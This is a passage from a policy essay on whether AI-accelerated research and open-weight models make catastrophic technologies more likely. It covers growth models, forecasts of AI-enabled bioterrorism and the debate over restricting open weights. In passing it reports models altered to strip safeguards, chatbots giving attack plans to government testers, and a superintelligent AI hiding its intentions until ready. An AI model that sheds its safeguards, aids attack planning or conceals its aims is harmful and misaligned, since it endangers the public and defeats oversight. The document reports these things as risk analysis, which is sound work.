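MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the fullest case for the first and third premises. They expect that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total research effort of AI systems would grow about 25-fold a year on current trends. Discoveries get harder as a field matures, and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century's progress in ten years would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over that time, or nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario,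 it grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

To illustrate the third premise, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In this scenario, the first nuclear bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have led to a course "filled with far more risks".

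If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, people would have less time to deal with each new danger, because they would not think, learn or negotiate any faster and many institutions would keep their old schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a century of ordinary technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise for many years, but they do not claim that rapid progress would be worse overall than progress at the usual rate.

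### The arithmetic of drawing faster

Suppose that each new invention has a 0.1% chance of being a black ball. The chance of drawing at least one in *n* draws is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

By this calculation, if the world makes 100 important inventions a decade and AI raises that to 1,000, the risk over the decade rises from about 9.5% to about 63%.

The 0.1% is made up, and it isn't clear what should count as one draw. The formula also treats the draws as independent, which probably exaggerates the risk, because there may be no black balls within reach. Suppose there is a 50% chance of that, and that otherwise each draw has a 0.2% chance of being black. The average chance per draw is still 0.1%, but the risk after 1,000 draws is 43% instead of 63%.

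A more basic problem is that the comparison ends after ten years. Without AI, people would make the same 1,000 inventions over a century, and the risk by then would also be 63%. In this model, AI brings the danger sooner but doesn't add to it. That matters a great deal to people alive today, and Bostrom notes that many would prefer an unavoidable disaster to happen after their deaths. But speed raises the total risk only if safety depends on when inventions arrive or in what order.

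### When speed changes the outcome

Suppose a weapon would take 30 years of research at today's pace. Protection against it would take 20 years of research and another five to put in place, because governments have to pass laws and companies have to build and install equipment. Without AI, the protection is ready after 25 years, five years before the weapon. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the weapon arrives after three years and the protection after seven (two of research and five to put it in place), so the world is exposed for four years.

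In general, let *W* be the research time for the weapon, *P* the research time for the protection, *I* the time needed to install it, and *s* the speed of research relative to today. The protection comes first if

*P*/*s* + *I* < *W*/*s*, which means *s* < (*W* − *P*)/*I*.

In the example, the limit is (30 − 20)/5 = 2, so any speed-up of more than twofold puts the weapon first.

The same reasoning can also support faster research. If the weapon takes 20 years of research and the protection takes 30, the weapon comes first with or without AI. The world is then exposed for (*P* − *W*)/*s* + *I* years, or 15 years without AI and six with a tenfold speed-up. If each exposed year carries a 2% risk of devastation, AI reduces the total risk from 26% to 11%.

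The third premise holds in both examples, because installation takes five years in each, yet AI increases the danger in one and reduces it in the other. The three premises therefore don't establish the conclusion by themselves. Protection must also have been on course to arrive first, or nearly first, and nobody knows how often that happens. If no protection is possible, the exposure never ends, and AI only makes it start earlier.

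Weapons have slow stages too, such as testing and production. If these take as long as installing the protection, the two delays cancel, and faster research doesn't change which comes first. The danger in the first example depends on the assumption that the weapon is ready to use as soon as the research is done. That assumption fits "easy nukes" much better than it fits the actual history of biological weapons.

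### The case that faster growth is safer

Economists have worked out the second example in much more detail. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines how the speed of technological progress affects the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, which is far worse than Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

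They distinguish two kinds of risk. State risk comes from having a technology and recurs every year the technology exists, as with nuclear arsenals. Transition risk comes from developing something new, which is like drawing a ball from the urn.

With state risk, faster progress improves the chance of survival. Let *X* be the sum of the yearly risks, so that the chance of survival is e^(−*X*). Suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous stage that lasts 100 years at today's pace, with a risk of 0.5% a year. Then *X* is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61%. At twice the pace, the stage lasts 50 years, *X* is 0.25 and the chance of survival is 78%. If progress stopped partway through, the yearly risk would continue forever and catastrophe would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that even going back to the technology of 1924 would mean living through the nuclear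 standoffs again.

With transition risk, the answer depends on whether inventions are more dangerous when many arrive together. In the model, yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Faster progress also shortens each stage, so total risk is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. The table shows the results for the example above, with *X* equal to 0.5 at today's pace.

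| Source of risk | ζ | *X* at double speed | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having dangerous technologies | 0 | 0.25 | 78% |
| Each invention, however fast they come | 1 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Inventions, more so when they come together | 2 | 1 | 37% |

The middle row matches the urn arithmetic, where speed made no difference to the total. The economist Charles Jones used the same assumption in a model he compared to Russian roulette. In the bottom row, rapid change is itself dangerous, for example because regulators can't keep up with several new technologies at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse's third premise is a reason to think ζ is above 1, but nobody has measured ζ.

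Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that people give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, because additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Yearly risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, and faster growth brings the safer period closer. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

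These results depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI. One is that all technologies speed up equally, whereas AI is speeding up some fields far more than others. Another is that the world is on course to become steadily safer, because otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed. The argument from wealth also assumes that governments make good trade-offs between safety and consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy falls far short of this.

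The paper includes an example in which acceleration is fatal. Yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor. This factor falls over time as 1/(1 + *t*)², however fast technology advances, which is the third premise in mathematical form. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)ᵏ with *k* below 1, total risk is finite and civilization may survive. If AI pushes *k* above 1, total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. With *k* at 1.5, for example, yearly risk still falls, but too slowly to keep total risk finite.

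The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection to an earlier version of the model. According to a forum summary of his argument, that version tied risk to consumption, but the growth of technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers this, because risk in it rises with technology unless policy holds it down. Aschenbrenner conceded in the earlier version that catastrophe might be impossible to avert if growth strongly increases risk and research yields quickly diminishing returns. Other economic models are less favourable to speed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes cases where someone weighing the harms and benefits would prefer not to develop transformative AI.

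### Whether invention is random

The urn arithmetic gives every invention the same chance of being black. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats technological change as essentially random. Engineers develop, test and improve a technology over a long time, and each step builds on what they already know. Ćirković thinks people could therefore map possible technologies in advance, much as strategy games display a "tech tree" of what players can unlock. People could then identify the black balls before drawing them and leave them in the urn.

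He compares this to repairing a car. An owner who knows nothing about engines might despair at the thousands of parts that could have failed, but a good mechanic knows roughly what each group of parts does and which ones tend to wear out, which is enough to find the fault. Ćirković accepts that the space of possible technologies is enormous, but points out that experts have often declared things impossible shortly before someone did them.

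The criticism applies more to the arithmetic than to Bostrom, who suggests giving the balls different textures that offer clues to their colour. History suggests that dangerous inventions are partly predictable. Szilard's idea of a chain reaction came as a surprise, but he saw the danger 12 years before anyone built a bomb. Such foresight could let people prepare for an invention even when they can't predict the discovery behind it.

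A detailed map would help people looking for black balls as well as people avoiding them. Its makers would also face Szilard's problem of having to reveal a danger to warn others about it. A coarser map that identified risky fields without describing any weapon would be safer to publish, though less precise.

### Choosing which inventions come first

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. Bostrom observes that the idea makes no sense in the plain urn model, where no one can predict a ball's colour before drawing it. It requires some ability, even a poor one, to tell which research is risky. Changing the order of inventions can be enough, so no one has to prevent a dangerous one forever.

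The idea answers the criticism about randomness by using people's partial foresight. It also avoids much of the dispute about growth, which concerns speeding up or slowing down everything at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves write that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may well reduce the risk of pandemics more than changing the pace of all research. They favour targeted safety measures that do little to slow general progress.

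In the first weapon example, if governments prepare in advance and cut the installation time from five years to one, the limit on safe acceleration rises from twofold to tenfold without any slowing of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparations of this kind against biological attack, including germ-killing ultraviolet light in buildings, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for tracking new pathogens. Bostrom adds technologies that make secret weapons programmes easier to detect. Much of this work is building and buying things, so it doesn't have to wait for more capable AI.

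AI companies could apply the principle directly, because they decide which research their models assist. They could give cheap access to people working on vaccines and refuse to help with the most dangerous experiments. But protective and dangerous inventions are often tied together. Some defences also create danger, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of missile defence. A country with a truly effective shield could launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation, so its rivals might strike before the shield was finished.

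Bostrom regards differential development as only a partial solution. It can buy time, but it helps little if the protection is much harder to invent than the weapon, or if attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances. It also depends on cooperation among many competing inventors.

### How much AI has sped up research so far

AI has most clearly sped up research in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem about the limits of efficient computation, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). A few years earlier, AI could not do research at this level.

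Computers can check a proof step by step, which is one reason AI sped up mathematics first. Hall explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that a prediction about what a protein does needs a laboratory test, and reports that AI has not accelerated drug discovery or experimental biology nearly as much. A mathematical result could be dangerous, for example by breaking widely used encryption, but most candidate black balls are physical technologies that somebody would have to build and test.

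*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on other fields. It draws on a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, and more than 2,600 specialized scientific models. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

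About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week allows about 18% more work, which is useful but far short of a tenfold speed-up. The figures are scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have attracted frequent AI users. Google employees led the study, and Google sells AI to scientists. But average hours saved can miss rare breakthroughs, a few of which may matter more than everyone's routine work.

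Other studies support this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Anthropic studied about 207,000 research sessions for *How scientists use Claude* (2026) and found that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they consider hardest. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, however, 98% of scientists thought that AI would increase the rate of discovery in their field.

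A simple formula shows why the bottleneck matters. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*k*)

times as fast. If half of a project's time goes on experiments, then even instant thinking only doubles its speed. To reach a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to shorten at least 90% of the work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes experimental testing as expensive and slow, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the most urgent question for policymakers and science funders.

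MacAskill and Moorhouse anticipated this objection and reply that fields needing few experiments could produce a century of progress by themselves, that simulations could replace some experiments, and that abundant AI labour would make the remaining ones far more informative. Robots could eventually do much of the physical work, though the automated laboratories discussed earlier are still expensive and can run only a narrow range of experiments. The reply is plausible for total progress, but a black ball is a particular invention, and rapid progress in mathematics may not bring a dangerous biological invention any closer.

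Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of social change to depend more on people and organizations than on what AI can do. They regard AI as transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But companies, hospitals and governments take time to reorganize around a new technology, however capable it is.

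If Kapoor and colleagues are right that adoption is slow, this could delay protection more than attack, because a new medicine or a better defence helps only after many organizations adopt it, while a weapon may need just one group willing to use it. That would strengthen the third premise. Their recommendation is consistent with this reading: they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central.

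### What locally run models add

Frontier laboratories are making most of the AI discoveries that attract attention, and they use more computing power than anyone has at home. If models that run on home computers are about a year behind, frontier models could usually have helped with the same invention a year earlier. The first person to draw a black ball with AI's help would therefore probably be using a frontier model. But if companies trained their models to refuse a whole line of research, a dangerous discovery in that area might not be made until someone pursued it with a local model without that restriction.

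Open weights affect control over dangerous research more than its speed. Differential technological development requires someone to be able to hold that research back. If ten companies control all the models capable of some dangerous research, and each independently has a 99% chance of deciding against it, the chance that all ten hold back is about 90%. If 1,000 independent groups have such a model, with the same 99% chance each, the chance that all of them hold back is about 0.004%. A group may go ahead without malice, because it thinks the benefits are worth the risk or doesn't notice the danger.

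The calculation assumes that every group could complete the research, which is unlikely for anything that needs a well-equipped laboratory. Governments can also influence the direction of research without controlling any model, because they fund much of it, license some facilities and can require checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Open weights remove one means of control but leave these in place, so governments lose the most control in fields where researchers need only a computer.

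Central control also has drawbacks. The few companies in control may choose research directions for profit or prestige and neglect defences that nobody will pay for. University scientists and small non-profit groups can use open weights to work on those defences. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties to keep access to frontier AI, because they also worry that whoever controls it could seize power. Broad access doesn't require releasing weights, but the risk of a power grab limits how far anyone should concentrate control for the sake of safety.

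### A black ball or an earlier draw

If AI only helps people invent a black-ball technology sooner than they would have anyway, then that technology is the black ball and AI is an accelerator. If speeding up invention were enough to make something a black ball, universities and the printing press would be black balls too.

AI would do more than speed up invention if it caused a weapon to arrive before the protection against it, when the protection would otherwise have come first. In the first weapon example, civilization is safe without AI but exposed for four years with it, so AI would be a necessary part of any disaster in those years.

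Even so, "extremely likely" devastation is a demanding condition. A 2% risk per year adds up to only about 8% over four years. The total reaches 94% if the risk is 50% a year, but a weapon that dangerous would have to be about as easy to make and as destructive as those in Bostrom's worst scenarios. Nobody has yet identified a real pair of inventions that fits this description.

The case against locally run models in particular is even weaker. If every open-weight model disappeared, companies would still use closed ones for research and most of the acceleration would remain, although it would change who could decide not to pursue a dangerous invention.

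## Forecasts of AI-enabled attacks and the dispute over waiting for a warning

Governments have to decide what to do about open-weight models before anyone knows whether the models will contribute to a disaster, and forecasts are one guide. In two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. Participants expected more capable AI to raise that chance severalfold. People who agree that there is some danger still disagree about whether to restrict open weights now or wait until a smaller attack shows that restrictions are necessary.

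### Predicting the Active Site trial

Before Active Site had results from its laboratory trial of novices, the institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the predictions with the results. The table shows the median predictions of how many novices would complete all three core tasks, and ratios calculated from those medians.

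| | Internet alone | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Most forecasters overestimated the success rates both with and without AI, and expected AI to help much more than it did. Superforecasters came closest to the two rates, and virologists were furthest off. But virologists expected the smallest ratio between the two rates, so they were arguably the least wrong about how much AI helped. The groups of forecasters were small, so these differences could be due to chance.

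The same people estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an attack or a laboratory accident, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%.

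Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%. If half of the novices succeeded, the median was 1.3%.

In these answers, risk rises much less than novices' success does. The increases are close to what would result if a third of the risk grew in proportion to the number of novices who succeed, while the rest, such as accidents and attacks by trained people, stayed the same. Under that assumption, five times as many successful novices would multiply the risk by 2.3 (2/3 + 5/3), and ten times as many would multiply it by 4. The forecasters' figures imply 2.3 and 4.3, though they may have reasoned quite differently.

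They did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

### Closed weights and DNA screening

The institute's earlier study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about biological risk and protective measures. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

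In another scenario from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, AI has enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that scenario, but at 0.4% if developers kept frontier models closed and protected them against attempts to get around their refusals, and DNA companies screened customers and orders. Together, these measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 89%.

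This figure doesn't show how much closed weights alone would achieve. Screening might account for most of the reduction, since it works regardless of which model gave the advice.

### Forecasts of larger disasters

An outbreak that kills 100,000 people would have to be about 12,000 times deadlier to reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation. A survey from May and June 2026 asked about an event closer to that threshold, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. Rapid progress means that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

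These figures cover every way AI might cause such a catastrophe, so the share from locally run models must be smaller, and even 10% is far from "extremely likely". But some forecasters gave lower estimates because they expected smaller warning events to lead to protective rules first. Those estimates can't be used to show that waiting for a warning is safe, because they depend on that assumption.

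The survey also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Respondents most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The first big warning about AI might therefore have little to do with open weights.

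### What forecasts are worth without precedents

It will be hard to tell whether the outbreak forecasts were accurate. Ten years without an outbreak would do little to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%, because the chance of such a decade is 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher.

Judging by the predictions that researchers could check, forecasters seem to underestimate how quickly models will pass tests and overestimate how much those models will help a novice in a laboratory. Most experts in the 2025 study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the written test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Respondents to the Active Site survey expected AI to help novices more than it did.

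The two studies' forecasts are also hard to reconcile. The first study linked a result like o3's to a 1.5% risk. The second began after that result, but its median forecaster still put the risk at 0.3%. The studies differed somewhat in their participants and their definition of an outbreak, but even so, either the 1.5% was too high or the later forecasters gave the test result too little weight.

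Very low probabilities can also lead officials to ignore a danger altogether. According to Brookings (2020), the FBI and the Federal Aviation Administration did not act on warnings about aircraft as weapons before September 11, 2001, because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) identifies the more basic problem that analysts can't assign probabilities to harms they haven't thought of.

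One response is to estimate the cost of specific disasters without first agreeing on how likely they are. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government do the same for the most severe AI risks.

Lawson (2026) argues in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* that dramatic predictions about technology in the late 1990s helped distract the United States from the growing threat of Islamic extremist terrorism, and that officials are repeating the mistake with AI. His argument has some support from the record of cyber forecasts. People had predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s, but it never arrived, and the security researcher Joshua Saxe discussed why in a 2026 interview with ChinaTalk.

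The surveys are more useful for comparing measures, or for learning what evidence would change respondents' minds, than for their exact percentages. They do show that few respondents think devastation is nearly certain.

### Predictions about the first major attack

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out what could have caused it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major terrorist attack that uses AI. Distributors matter especially for open weights because copies and altered versions spread through the websites that host them.

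The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may happen. A single attack could prove several of them wrong, whereas an estimate of a 0.3% yearly risk would take decades to check. But the predictions can't be checked until an attack happens, so they can't help anyone decide whether to wait for one.

In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) reported finding about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately altered to remove safeguards. He said that people who make sexual abuse images of children already prefer open models because these models work offline, where hardly anyone can moderate their use. He added that filtering training data makes models about ten times more resistant to tampering, though still not resistant enough. In the talk's title, he calls powerful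 open-weight models "wonderful" and "inevitable" as well as "terrible".

For *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026), another Belfer author, interviewed former members of Boko Haram, who said that the group had begun using AI years earlier. Juelich also cites a November 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress and got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Those are all commercial services, so the first major AI-enabled attack might not involve an open-weight model.

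### The industry letter and the replies

More than a hundred companies, including Intel, Amazon and Hugging Face, supported the July 2026 letter against premature restrictions on open weights. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that, in their view, criminals will get open models whatever the law says, and everyone else can use the same models to defend themselves. He adds an argument about freedom, which is that people who hold the weights own their AI, while customers of a closed service can use it only as the company allows.

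Anthropic, the most prominent company missing from the letter, said it supported "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander finds this ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year and, as far as he could tell, Anthropic did not say what should happen then. Taken literally, the statement would make each model's release depend on what it can do. That is narrower than a ban on open weights, but it could soon rule out the most capable open models. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells the chips that open models run on.

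Alexander could not find anyone who admitted to leading a campaign against open weights. Some officials in the Trump administration lean against open-weight models because the best ones are Chinese, but they have not asked for a full ban. Most AI safety organizations have stayed neutral. A few have proposed policies that would be incompatible with open weights, but they describe this as a side effect.

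Others want more scrutiny before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that open weights favour attackers and can't be recalled, so developers have to get the decision right beforehand. It also questions whether current tests are good enough. After extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Tests can give developers good reason to withhold a model, but they are much less able to show that release is safe.

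*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a problem that all countries share, because released models cross borders. Its research priorities include testing what a model could do after deliberate retraining and developing tools to trace harmful models already in circulation.

### Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander doubts that open weights will last, but he would rather let events settle the matter than campaign for a ban now. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters and loves reacting to them, citing September 11, COVID and the Hugging Face intrusion as examples. In his view, campaigning for action in advance uses up political goodwill and usually fails, so he would campaign early only if waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

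A takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready. In his view, crime with open-weight models doesn't, because hackers would do billions of dollars in damage and governments would respond. He also expects AI to make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. A campaign of anthrax letters might then kill two people instead of one, and a panicked government would ban open weights long before anyone could kill millions.

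Some people who fear such restrictions also expect an attack to lead to them. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) warned that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack could lead to heavy-handed rules, including limits on distributing models, that would benefit China. To make such an attack less likely, it recommends that AI companies take conventional terrorism as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

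Alexander himself names the best counterargument: bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI's help is still modest. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubles every six months, that leaves four and a half years for a warning, and if it doubles every two months, only a year and a half. Suppose that attacks alarming enough to serve as a warning happen at random, on average once every two years. The chance of having none in *T* years is

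e^(−*T*/2),

which is 11% for the slower pace and 47% for the faster one.

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. With two alarming attacks a year, the chance of no warning falls to 5% even at the faster pace. He also expects hacking alone to get people's attention.

But an attack works as a warning about AI only if people learn that AI was involved, and they may never find out if the model ran locally. There may also be no single obvious shock. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The United States has not banned open weights in response to Boko Haram's use of AI or the production of abuse images with open models, so some serious harms evidently don't provoke the reaction Alexander predicts.

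On the other hand, governments may act before a disaster. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030, while the experts' answers imply only about a 16% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2031. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although no major AI-enabled terrorist attack had happened. It could suspend access after release because the models were closed.

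### When a warning comes too late

Bostrom agrees that disaster creates political will. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, he expects governments could probably win support for drastic controls after several cities had been destroyed, but by then the knowledge would have spread. He concludes that in some scenarios, worldwide surveillance would have to be in place before the dangerous technology is invented. If a discovery is simple enough to use as soon as it is published, the first attack might come only days after the first report, while a system to prevent attacks everywhere would take years to build.

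Alexander's argument depends on harm growing in steps, which is more plausible for some attacks than for others. Hacking has a long record of small and medium-sized attacks, so a sudden jump to devastation seems unlikely. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and Alexander notes that most of the classic agents of bioterrorism "don't scale". But a contagious disease could kill billions after a single release, as in Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, so the first successful attack might come too late to serve as a warning.

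### Irreversible releases and the closed models' lead

Closed models generally reach each level of ability first, about six months before the largest open ones and perhaps a year before models that fit on a home computer. Alexander, writing about AI takeover, thinks this gives people time to prepare. If companies can make closed models reliably safe, those models could warn people about dangerous open ones and help plan a response. The lead could also help against human misuse, since tests of a closed model might reveal a danger before open models pose it. Z.ai added a little to this time by delaying the release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks.

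Closed models' lead over open ones is less helpful if the warning has to be an attack. Closed models have safeguards and monitoring, so the first damaging attack could come from an open model even if closed models had the ability earlier. By then, the weights would be public, and a ban could stop only later models.

How much that matters depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a warning attack happens when open models have made attackers twice as effective, and a ban takes a year. If effectiveness doubles every six months, the models released by the time of the ban make attackers eight times as effective, or 128 times if it doubles every two months. In Alexander's anthrax example, that means eight or 128 deaths instead of one. Either would be terrible but far short of devastation. His argument can therefore hold even though nobody can recall weights, as long as harm grows in steps and the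 ban comes reasonably soon.

The released models might also become more dangerous after the ban. Alexander points out that people without a frontier laboratory's resources can use an open model but can't improve on it as its developer could. States have more resources, and the ChinaTalk interview discusses how they might further train models such as GLM and Kimi into "billion-dollar cyber weapons". An American ban also wouldn't bind the Chinese companies that release the best open models, unless China agreed to something similar.

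Some protections take much longer than a ban. The US rules on screening DNA orders, for example, will have taken about three years to go from a first framework to full effect, far longer than the lead closed models have over home computers. In an interview with Executive Functions about bioweapons, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall of the Harvard Kennedy School discussed a programme "built before the crisis rather than during it". The Belfer paper also warns that companies must act now, according to Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*

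Governments could prepare for attacks now and decide separately whether to restrict open-weight releases. DNA screening, software repair and disease surveillance take years to put in place and are useful whichever models attackers have. Alexander's position allows for this, because he supports policies that are good for other reasons even if they happen to make things harder for open weights.

### Closing a vulnerability in time

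In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when someone discovers an easy method of destruction. It closes when affordable protection becomes available, or when technology regresses so far that nobody can use the method.

A ban on new releases can't fix a vulnerability created by weights already released, but tighter control of dangerous materials, software repairs or quick responses to outbreaks might. If ordinary governments can fix it with these measures before anyone causes devastation, the technology is a gray ball, even if people die in the meantime. A black ball destroys civilization by default, which means even with ordinary laws and defences in place.

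Survival alone doesn't prove that a technology was a gray ball, though. Suppose the only way to prevent devastation was to monitor every home computer in the world, and governments managed it in time. Civilization would have survived by leaving the semi-anarchic default condition, but the models on those computers would still have been a black ball.
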